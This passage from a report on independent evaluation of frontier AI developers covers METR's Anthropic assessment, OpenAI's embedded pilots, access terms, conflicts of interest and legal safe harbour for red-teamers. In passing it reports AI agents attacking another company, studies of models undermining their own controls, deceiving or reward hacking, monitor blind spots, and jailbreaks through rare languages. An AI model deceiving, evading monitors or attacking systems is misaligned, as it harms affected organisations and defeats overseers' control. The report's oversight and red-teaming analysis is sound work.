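METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. One is that Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its scores showed. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year since, the ratio would be 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13.6 points, the ratio would be only 1.4 at the same recent rate. The other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The public data aren't enough to tell which is right. Anthropic's models are also getting close to the maximum score on many of the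 benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate of progress doubled and the effects simply add up, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

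Access to unreleased models affected the result, because the latest models' scores raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. The internal models' scores also make it very difficult to argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

**What the private version of the risk report added.** In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR also received, as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded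 two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two", which is hard to dispute.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to crossing certain thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But the review considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, concluded from the published text that Anthropic had since crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

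METR reviewed the August report in parts, and on 20 October it had already published a review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. The gap described here between the private and public versions concerns only the section on automated research, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are. But it gives evaluators a good reason to ask for both versions of any safety document and compare them line by line.

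Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. They covered important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow research. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

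Anthropic's reason is credible, because a competitor would learn a great deal from a list of which algorithms had improved and by how much. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Amodei had called for slower progress in September, while METR was still at work. Publishing the list might speed up the race he wanted to slow. But the redactions also withhold a lot of evidence that readers need. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert might have read it differently. Anyone who wants to know whether the acceleration will continue needs to know about the bottlenecks, and has to accept METR's judgement of them.

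Anthropic also cancelled, midway through the study, METR's check of how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. Unlike a redaction, which leaves the evaluator's conclusion intact, the cancellation left nobody outside the company with an answer. METR reported the cancellation, so readers know that nobody has verified the division.

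METR's assessment covered AI research alone. Anthropic's other outside evaluators include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture.

### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". He did so after Anthropic had made its own promise and details of the Hugging Face incident had become public. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted assessors to test and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under one principle, the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a delay is reasonable for an exploitable security weakness, provided the contract sets a deadline.

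OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz remarks that the company did not mention Altman's promise.

Apollo Research has the largest publicly described team. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone would notice it in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI will supply selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, and behaviour its monitors flagged. Apollo plans two public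 reports.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and examine samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another study, which would test the monitoring.

Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will use at least one internal model, read models' full written reasoning, and see many transcripts from earlier training and testing. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and desks. A fuller assessment should follow in early 2027.

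Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks, will use its software to analyse models during training. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. It may well make models safer, but a committee or regulator should not count it as an independent assessment in the same sense as the other three.

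Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

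Such a rule will discourage employees with the most to tell from speaking. Someone who thinks managers ignored a warning is unlikely to say so if those managers must hear about the meeting first. Von Arx argues for interviews because employees help evaluators find their blind spots, but an approved list tends to contain people whose views the company already knows.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule has some merit, since an employee can misremember or know only part of a story. In practice, Apollo must treat each conversation as a lead and look for a supporting record, which it will sometimes not find without access to Slack.

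The restriction on Transluce may be more serious. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was internal. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a dangerous tendency in a similar prototype, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report, but not the public or Hugging Face.

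Responding to critics, OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list, and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Its frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both statements are consistent with what the assessors have published, and the checkpoints and monitoring records are much more than outsiders usually get. But an employee can open a colleague's document or ask a colleague a question without a contract amendment, so on the published terms, OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

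### The three cases compared

| | Hugging Face investigation | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Three researchers | Equal to about 2.5 full-time people | Four organisations, including six people from Apollo |
| Time | Six days on site | Eleven weeks | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Question | How did the agents behave, reason and cooperate? | Has the company's progress sped up, and is AI the cause? | Do models misbehave in training and internal use, and would the company notice? |
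| Evidence seen | Records of the agents' activity, mostly from one week | Internal measurements, scores of unreleased models, forecasts, about 15 interviews | Selected models, checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Main finding | About 1,200 agents cooperated and about 700 attacked | Progress about twice as fast, with 1.3 or 3 times also possible | None yet, as the work has only begun |
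| Withheld | The main model, and any judgement of safeguards or of OpenAI's response | Most of the evidence METR found most informative, and a check on computing power | Internal Slack, free contact with staff, and publication of Transluce's results on internal models |

The investigators of the incident had the least time and the narrowest question, yet they could publish nearly everything that mattered to their conclusions. METR saw far more at Anthropic but could publish far less of it, partly because of the subject. Measurements of research progress help a competitor build a better model, while an account of how agents attacked another company is embarrassing but doesn't help competitors in that way. Someone planning a study should therefore expect the hardest arguments about redaction where the evidence is commercially valuable, and should look early for a second, less sensitive measure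 that could support the same conclusion, as AECI did for METR.

### Arranging an embedded study

The cases suggest an order of work for anyone who has to negotiate such a stay.

1. Write down the questions, and next to them the questions that the company wants to exclude. For an incident, the period should begin with the first warning that anyone in the company recorded. A study of the Hugging Face incident would then begin no later than May.
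2. List the systems that could hold the answers: models and checkpoints, training and test transcripts, monitoring alerts, incident tickets, internal messages, and the minutes of decisions. For each one, state whether the evaluator may search it, sample it or only receive extracts. For each model, state whether the evaluator may run it. Have the company suspend routine deletion before the first visit.
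3. Draw samples independently. If staff mishandled 5% of monitoring alerts, 60 alerts chosen at random have a 95% chance of including at least one of those. Sixty alerts chosen by the company may include none.
4. Secure private interviews. The evaluator should pick people from a full staff list, meet them without a manager or lawyer present, and have permission to talk to anyone who comes forward. The company should promise in writing not to punish them. The evaluator can then look for documents that confirm what they said.
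5. Reserve part of the time, perhaps a quarter, for questions that come up during the work. METR's freedom to set priorities within OpenAI's training run is a good model, and a fixed list of permitted searches is a poor one.
6. Name one contact at the company with the authority to open systems, and a deputy. Internal tools and teams change quickly, and an evaluator can lose days whenever a login stops working or a contact moves to another job.
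7. Agree on who decides disputes. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. That is better than having no appeal, though everyone who can rule on the dispute belongs to OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it.
8. Keep a log of every request and publish it with the findings. Transluce has undertaken to report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

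A log needs only a few columns. These entries use limits from the three cases:

| Item | Outcome | Effect on the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Running the main model from the incident | Not available | Investigators can't test what caused the behaviour |
| Division of computing power between capability and safety work | Planned, then cancelled by the company | No finding |
| Details of research bottlenecks | Seen, then redacted | Readers can't judge for themselves how long the acceleration may last |
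| Internal Slack messages | Not available to any assessor | Assessors can't see what staff told one another about a problem |

The log also helps the next evaluator, who can ask for the same item and point out that the company refused it before. If several evaluators publish logs in the same format, a standards committee can see which refusals are common and which are specific to one company.

Without such a log, readers can look for other signs that a stay was too restricted: the report cites only documents the company prepared for it, all the interviews were with people the company nominated, or a conclusion about the present depends on evidence from before a major change. The last sign is easy to overlook. METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They published in October, describing weaknesses in the system as it stood on or before 21 July.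 OpenAI says it has since repaired those that affected systems in use, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR has not verified this.

### Cost and staff time

Developers object that embedded evaluators take up the time of staff the company can't easily spare. Someone has to prepare the data, supervise access, answer questions and check the evaluators' draft for secrets. The engineers who understand the monitoring system also maintain it, and during an incident they are busy repairing the damage.

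The evaluators' time gives a rough idea of scale. The Hugging Face team used at most 18 working days on site, METR at Anthropic about 140, and Apollo's six people will use about 500 if they all work full time. The developers pay for little of this directly. METR, Redwood and Transluce accepted no fee for these studies, though the companies supply computing power and sometimes equipment. Donors pay most of the cost, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million from them in six months.

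The time that the developer's staff spend is harder to estimate, because no company has published a figure. Interviews are probably a small part of it. If each of METR's 15 interviews took two hours of an employee's time, including preparation, together they took 30 hours, less than one person's working week. Assembling the data and reviewing the draft must have taken much longer. But a company that wants its own risk report to be accurate has to assemble much of the same data anyway, and the more the company wants to redact, the longer the review takes.

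Short, narrow studies can achieve a lot with few resources. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic only had to host and support one person. A developer with few staff could start with a similar exercise and agree to a longer stay later.

Several companies can also take part in the same evaluation, as four developers did for METR's Frontier Risk Report. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then a public one after the companies had approved the non-public information in it. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of at every release. A developer can prepare its records once for a periodic review and give them to several evaluators.

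The objection therefore justifies limiting how many evaluators a company hosts at once and delaying some interviews during an emergency, but not refusing to preserve the records in the meantime or excluding the company's response from the scope. It is also weaker for the largest developers, which can hire people to support evaluators, than for a small developer with only one engineer who knows the system.

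Limiting the number of places also has a drawback. METR took part in all three cases, and Redwood's staff worked with it in one of them, so a few organisations with similar interests, methods and donors are becoming the public's main source of knowledge about what happens inside these companies. They have concentrated on loss of control and the pace of research. An economist who wants to know how an assistant affects employment, or a doctor who studies its medical advice, has no comparable access. A company that can't host more people could let such researchers submit questions to a team already on site, which would run the searches and publish the answers under the same rules as its own findings.

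## Terms on publication, trade secrets and independence

Before starting work, evaluators sign an access agreement with the developer. They can publish only what it allows, however much they see inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the agreement settle access rights, the handling of information, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection. Outsiders rarely see these agreements. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined twelve evaluation projects and had to judge access and independence from indirect signs, because the terms were not public. Readers of a finished report have the same problem, so the last column below lists signs of a weak clause.

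### The clauses of an access agreement

| Clause | Weak version | Strong version | How the weak version shows in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A fixed list of permitted tests | Questions to answer, with a right to follow new leads | The conclusions are narrower than the title |
| Confidentiality | Everything learned on site is secret | Only named categories are secret, until a set date | Little in it is new to someone who has read the company's own documents |
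| Review before publication | The company edits or approves the text | The company corrects facts and requests redactions, and the evaluator decides the wording | A note admits that the company edited it, or nothing explains who had the last word |
| Grounds for redaction | Any non-public information | A short, closed list, with a reason for each cut | Firm conclusions appear without the measurements behind them |
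| Time limits | None | A deadline for objections, after which the evaluator may publish | It appears months after the work, about a model that the company has replaced |
| Disputes | The company decides | An outside referee decides | It lists refusals without reasons |
| Payment | A fee that the company can withhold or decline to renew | Money from a pool, or a fee paid in advance whatever the findings | The funding statement is missing or vague |
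| Conflicts of interest | Staff declare current jobs only | Staff also declare past jobs, job talks, shares and family ties, and step aside where necessary | "No conflicts" appears without the period or people covered |
| Later employment | No rule | A waiting period before similar work for the company or a rival | Nothing shows until an author changes jobs |
| Describing the limits | The evaluator needs permission | The evaluator may always describe what it could not see or publish | It has no section on access |

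A good scope clause names the claims to be tested, as Apollo Research recommends. Constantin reports that OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, including the risks and conditions it covers. For example, "The monitor catches 95% of attempts by an agent to copy files out of its test environment" is specific enough for both sides to check, while "Our monitoring is effective" is too vague. The evaluator should be able to add claims, because a company that writes all of them can leave out whatever it doesn't want tested.

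Confidentiality clauses also govern laptops and notes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists reasonable controls, including company-managed devices and activity logs, but warns that too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment. Evaluators need to keep their notes where the company can't read or delete them. The clauses should also specify what employees may tell evaluators. Otherwise an engineer who answers a question has to guess whether the company will treat the answer as a leak.

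An example of a weak review clause comes from METR (2026), which assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text for Anthropic's own report on the model. METR took no payment and disclosed all this at the top of the page, but readers still can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed, if any. In the Hugging Face investigation, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), the investigators altered the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after OpenAI commented on it. Such changes may well improve a report, but a company has a lot to gain from a change of emphasis. Readers can judge the company's influence if the evaluator publishes its comments.

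METR's agreement with Anthropic allows redaction of "any non-public information", which covers almost everything the evaluators came to see. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is somewhat better. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit will be hard to enforce, since a company can usually find another reason to remove something embarrassing.

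The company gives up least by letting an evaluator describe the limits of its access, and an evaluator who has to give up other clauses should keep this one. Apollo Research calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of its pilot with OpenAI. The right has already been useful. On 4 December, weeks after the pilot was announced, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the work. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent a definite finding. If Apollo later reports that it found no subversion, readers can take those limits into account.

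### The trade-secret objection

Developers have good reasons to worry about what evaluators learn. A company training a leading model tries many ideas and discards most of them. A rival that knew which ones had worked could save months of experiments, even without seeing the code. An evaluator who spends weeks among the people running those experiments will remember some of the results, and will still know them after taking a job elsewhere. A confidentiality agreement forbids the evaluator to pass them on, but the company would struggle to prove that the evaluator's advice to a new employer was based on its experiments. The risk is greater because a few organisations evaluate several developers. METR finished its study at Anthropic in late October 2026 and signed up for one at OpenAI the next month.

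Publication gives the same information to everybody, so a very open report on a company's fast progress could speed up its rivals too.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over publication in negotiations with evaluators, according to two people familiar with the talks. It also reported that the companies feared embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The two sides were discussing whether company employees should watch the evaluators at work, and whether to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

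*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) gives more of the chronology and the companies' replies. Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought strict control over what evaluators published, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, while it kept a right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed secret details and let evaluators disclose large cuts.

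Anthropic's answer is hard to reconcile with its redactions to METR's assessment, published three weeks later, because METR had worked with the company before. Amodei's promise covered only "key findings", so the company kept it in a narrow sense. But readers also need the evidence to check a finding.

Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that secrets and evidence of risk can overlap, which leads to arguments and redactions. Suppose an evaluator plants 200 attacks and finds that a company's monitor misses 12 of them because it never reads the end of long files. The company can reasonably ask for time to fix the fault before anyone publishes the cause. But the count of 12 in 200, which a standards committee would want, gives rivals nothing to copy. In a study of research speed, the measurements are valuable to rivals, so the evaluator can't separate the evidence from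 the secret.

Concern that evaluators will carry secrets to a competitor justifies limits on what work they do next, but not control over their reports. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted the banks working on its share offering to teams of four and kept those bankers off OpenAI work for six months. A similar rule for individual evaluators would be reasonable. A rule for whole organisations would do much more harm, because a bank can assign other people to OpenAI, while only a few organisations can evaluate a leading AI developer. Developers also already face a larger risk of leaks from their own engineers, who know more than any visiting evaluator. California, where both companies are based, generally doesn't let employers stop staff from joining a competitor.

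Activity logs on company laptops would be better than having employees watch the evaluators, because an employee's presence would rule out private interviews. The logs would protect files just as well.

Developers can also accept a rival's scrutiny when the terms suit them. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* describes talks between two close rivals. Such tests can be done by querying a model, so the talks weaken the objection to sharing models much more than the objection to sharing training records.

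### Four ways to protect secrets and still publish

**Time-limited redaction** can mean that the company has a deadline for its objections, or that the redaction itself expires. An agreement should include both limits. Without a deadline, a company can delay a report until it no longer matters. Expiry works because many secrets lose value quickly in an industry that replaces its models within months. A detail published after a year would still be useful to a standards committee, which may work for several years, but it would come too late for anyone deciding whether a model is safe to use now. Some secrets stay valuable for longer, such as a training method still in use, so the company should be able to apply for an extension.

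**Disclosing what was removed** shows readers how much they must rely on the evaluator's judgement. METR did this with its table of evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the secret. Even with a good description, another laboratory can't repeat a measurement it has never seen.

**A neutral referee** would decide whether a passage is really a secret. None of the evaluators' agreements described so far has one. The referee would need to read only the disputed passage and each side's reasons, so the added risk of a leak is small. Finding suitable people will be harder, because most who understand training methods well enough have worked for a developer or an evaluator. Each side could name one person, and those two could choose a third. The contract should also set a rule for passages that are both secret and evidence of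 danger. One workable rule is to publish them unless they would give a rival a usable method.

**A full report to a regulator** handles the overlap best, because officials could act on evidence that competitors never see, as bank supervisors do. The regulator would need secure systems, staff who can understand the report, and the power to act on it. The OpenAI Foundation committee that will receive Transluce's unredacted findings is only a partial substitute for such a regulator. A confidential report also doesn't help outside scientists or engineers at other companies, the main readers Cotra had in mind, so it should accompany a public report.

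The four fit together in one procedure:

1. The evaluator sends the draft to the company and, where one exists, to the regulator.
2. The company has ten business days to mark passages. For each one, it names a ground from the agreed list and suggests a substitute wording.
3. The evaluator accepts the change or sends the passage to the referee, who decides within five business days.
4. The evaluator may publish any passage to which the company did not object in time.
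5. The report marks each gap with its subject, its effect on the conclusions and the date on which the redaction expires.

This delays a report by at most three weeks, plus any time agreed for fixing a security weakness. Ten days is a judgement, but it is more generous than the five business days that Anthropic accepted for objections in the copyright case.

### AEF-1 and the September letter

Evaluators who negotiate separately can end up with very different terms, and a company can choose the least demanding evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025 in an attempt to set minimum terms. Transluce's *Governance* describes the Forum as a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*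 (2026) lists staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio among its authors.

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their results. Among other conditions, the company under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. On the checklist, evaluators state whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the company or a direct competitor. METR used the checklist for the Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. AEF-1 is the evaluators' own document, and no recognised standards body has approved it, although the Forum calls it a standard. Its main benefit so far is that evaluators answer the same questions in different reports.

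The Forum went further in an open letter of 18 September 2026, six days after Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) began with more than 100 signatories and later passed 200. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Joy Buolamwini of *Gender Shades*, all signing in a personal capacity. The letter sets five conditions:

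1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them or give them other significant business, and no payment depends on the findings.
2. **Several viewpoints.** Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access. Redaction has a time limit and protects only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. Evaluators can also speak directly to the company's board.
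4. **Protection from retaliation.** A company can't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing the same kind of risk assessment would see, apart from sensitive customer data, and can talk to staff one to one.

Neither METR's agreement with Anthropic nor Transluce's with OpenAI meets all five conditions. Both fall short on the third, because METR could not publish most of its key evidence and Transluce can't publish results on internal models. Transluce's agreement also falls short on the fifth.

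The letter doesn't specify who decides whether an interest in intellectual property is "critical", which a company and an evaluator will argue about. It also permits a company to pay its evaluators, as long as the payment doesn't depend on what they find. Several signatories lead organisations that would get more work if companies accepted the conditions. The letter calls on every leading developer to admit evaluators, whereas a report by the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), presents outside assessment as something that can supplement a developer's internal work "where appropriate".

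### Gaps in the conflict-of-interest rules

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 makes evaluators look more independent than they are, and compares it with conflict-of-interest rules in science and medicine. An earlier post had criticised the Forum's members for their ties to the AI industry through donors and former employees, and people involved in the Forum had replied by pointing to AEF-1.

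The clearest gap is in timing. AEF-1's question about employment covers only people who work for the company or a competitor during the evaluation, so it misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. Bak-Coleman found that a member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, and that METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, credited a former OpenAI employee. A contributor to a Transluce report that tested GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to OpenAI's own report on that model.

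A second gap is that AEF-1 forbids control of the evaluator by the company under evaluation but not by that company's competitors, although the evaluator must disclose a competitor's shareholding. This could matter for Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI's models and received investment from Anthropic in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing public shows whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count ties to the maker of a competing product as relevant when they write medical guidelines. Panel members with such ties may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

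Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about relatives and colleagues, and that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The donor problem matters for organisations that refuse company money, such as METR, which relies on donations instead of fees. A donor whose fortune depends on AI shares could have the same interest in a reassuring report as the company.

AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts could still cover most of these cases, even where the checklist has no specific question. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own list of disclosures for the job talks, so METR told readers more than the employment question required. But a general duty leaves each evaluator to decide what counts as a conflict, and disclosure doesn't remove one. Someone negotiating for a job at a company should not assess it. The Forum could fix the timing problem by asking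 about the previous four years and any current job talks, and by adding a rule on when to step aside.

The hardest of Bak-Coleman's points to answer is that an evaluator that wants future access has a reason to be gentle, whoever pays its salaries. Disclosure forms can't remove that reason. The concern applies to METR's checks on Anthropic, because METR depends on the company for access and free use of its models, and the two organisations draw on the same small pool of specialists. Yet METR published things that an evaluator anxious to please would have left out, such as its criticism of Anthropic's risk report and the fact that a check on computing power was cancelled.

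Outsiders cannot know which criticisms METR softened or never wrote down. A conflict of interest would push METR towards reassurance, so readers can trust its criticisms of Anthropic more than its reassurances. A second evaluator with different donors and no wish to evaluate Anthropic again would be the best check on the reassuring findings.

### Who should choose and pay the evaluators

Anthropic pays Accenture for its embedded evaluators. When it announced this arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic is right, because a company that chooses and pays its evaluator can replace one it finds too strict.

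The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a neutral body to accredit and fund evaluators. If developers paid this body a fixed levy and it assigned the work, no company could reward or punish a particular evaluator. Evaluators would also be less influenced by the prospect of future access, as long as developers had to admit whoever the clearinghouse sent. An article in Tech Policy Press uses the example of the TÜV, the German inspection bodies that began with steam boilers, to argue for creating trusted third parties before the first disaster.

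AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would pay for accidents, so they would lose money if they accepted an assessment that understated the risk. This gives them a strong incentive to assess losses they can afford accurately, but a catastrophe could exceed an insurer's capital, and it would have little reason to prepare for damage beyond that point. Insurers also profit from knowing more about a risk than their competitors do, so they might share no more of their evidence with a standards committee than developers do.

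Until such a body exists, developers can rotate their evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends rotation to keep evaluators from becoming too familiar with the company, but a new team needs time to learn the company's systems. Few organisations are qualified, so it may be more practical to replace the lead evaluator every year or two and keep part of the team.

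## Legal protection for researchers without permission

Evaluators who sign an agreement with a developer can negotiate protection from retaliation. Most people who test AI models have agreed only to the terms of service, which often forbid the tests they want to run. Oversight needs these people too, because developers choose their evaluators and are unlikely to choose someone whose question could lead to a lawsuit. Reid Southen, an artist, helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning, explanation or refund. Suspensions like these can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

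Uninvited researchers also know things that a company's staff may not. Some found that people could get past GPT-4's safeguards by writing in languages that are rare online.

### What a researcher risks

A company is most likely to respond to a researcher who breaks its terms of service by closing their account, which can also end their other projects on the same models. Breaking the terms is also a breach of contract, so the company could sue. Midjourney warned users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

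Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 lets a company sue someone who uses a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software. Some violations of either law are crimes. It is unclear how far either law applies to someone who merely types a cleverly worded prompt.

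Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of seven companies. All seven banned certain kinds of output in their usage policies, so a researcher who prompts a model for hate speech to test whether it will produce any may break these policies. The table shows the situation in early 2024.

| Company | Protection for research | Suspended researchers, as far as the team knew | Appeal against suspension |
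|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, and from late January academic research on model safety | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, with Anthropic as sole judge of good faith | Yes | None found |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws only, with Meta as sole judge of good faith | No case reported | None found |
| Google | A bug bounty for security flaws | No case reported | None found |
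| Cohere | Adversarial testing allowed if the tester reports harmful output, but no explicit legal promise | No case reported | None found |
| Inflection | None | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes, more than any other | Yes |

The team withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't judge whether each one was unfair. Its examples of lawsuits and legal threats come mostly from conventional security research rather than from AI testing. But fear can change what people study even if nobody sues. Colleagues told the team that researchers picked milder topics or shared their results only with close contacts. The team didn't hear from anyone who had given up on such research, so its evidence can't show how much research was never done.

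### Two kinds of safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. Under the first, a **legal safe harbour**, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its published rules for reporting flaws. The company treats their testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim under section 1201, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. Someone other than the company must make the final decision on what counts as good faith.

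Under a **technical safe harbour**, the company also tries not to suspend those researchers' accounts, offers an appeal if it does, and restores access if the suspension was wrong. Researchers need this as well as a promise not to sue, because a company that won't sue can still end a study by closing an account, and keeping the account open doesn't rule out a later lawsuit.

Neither promise protects anyone from prosecution. In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research, but a test for racial bias may not count as security research. Generating some outputs, such as sexual images of children, can be illegal whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted governments to protect testing of that kind separately.

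In March 2024 the team published its proposal with an open letter, which more than 350 researchers and advocates signed. The clearest company response came from OpenAI, before the letter was out. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, OpenAI read an early draft of the paper and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though it left the limits of both unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a February 2025 policy brief based on the same review of seven companies, reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Many of these companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

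### The Copyright Office's decision

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from section 1201. One already covered security research when Jonathan Weiss petitioned in 2023 for another that would let people study bias in generative AI. Academics and security groups asked the Office to extend the proposed exemption to research on other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. An app industry association and groups representing creative industries opposed the exemption. So did the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which worried that it might cover disc players that contain AI.

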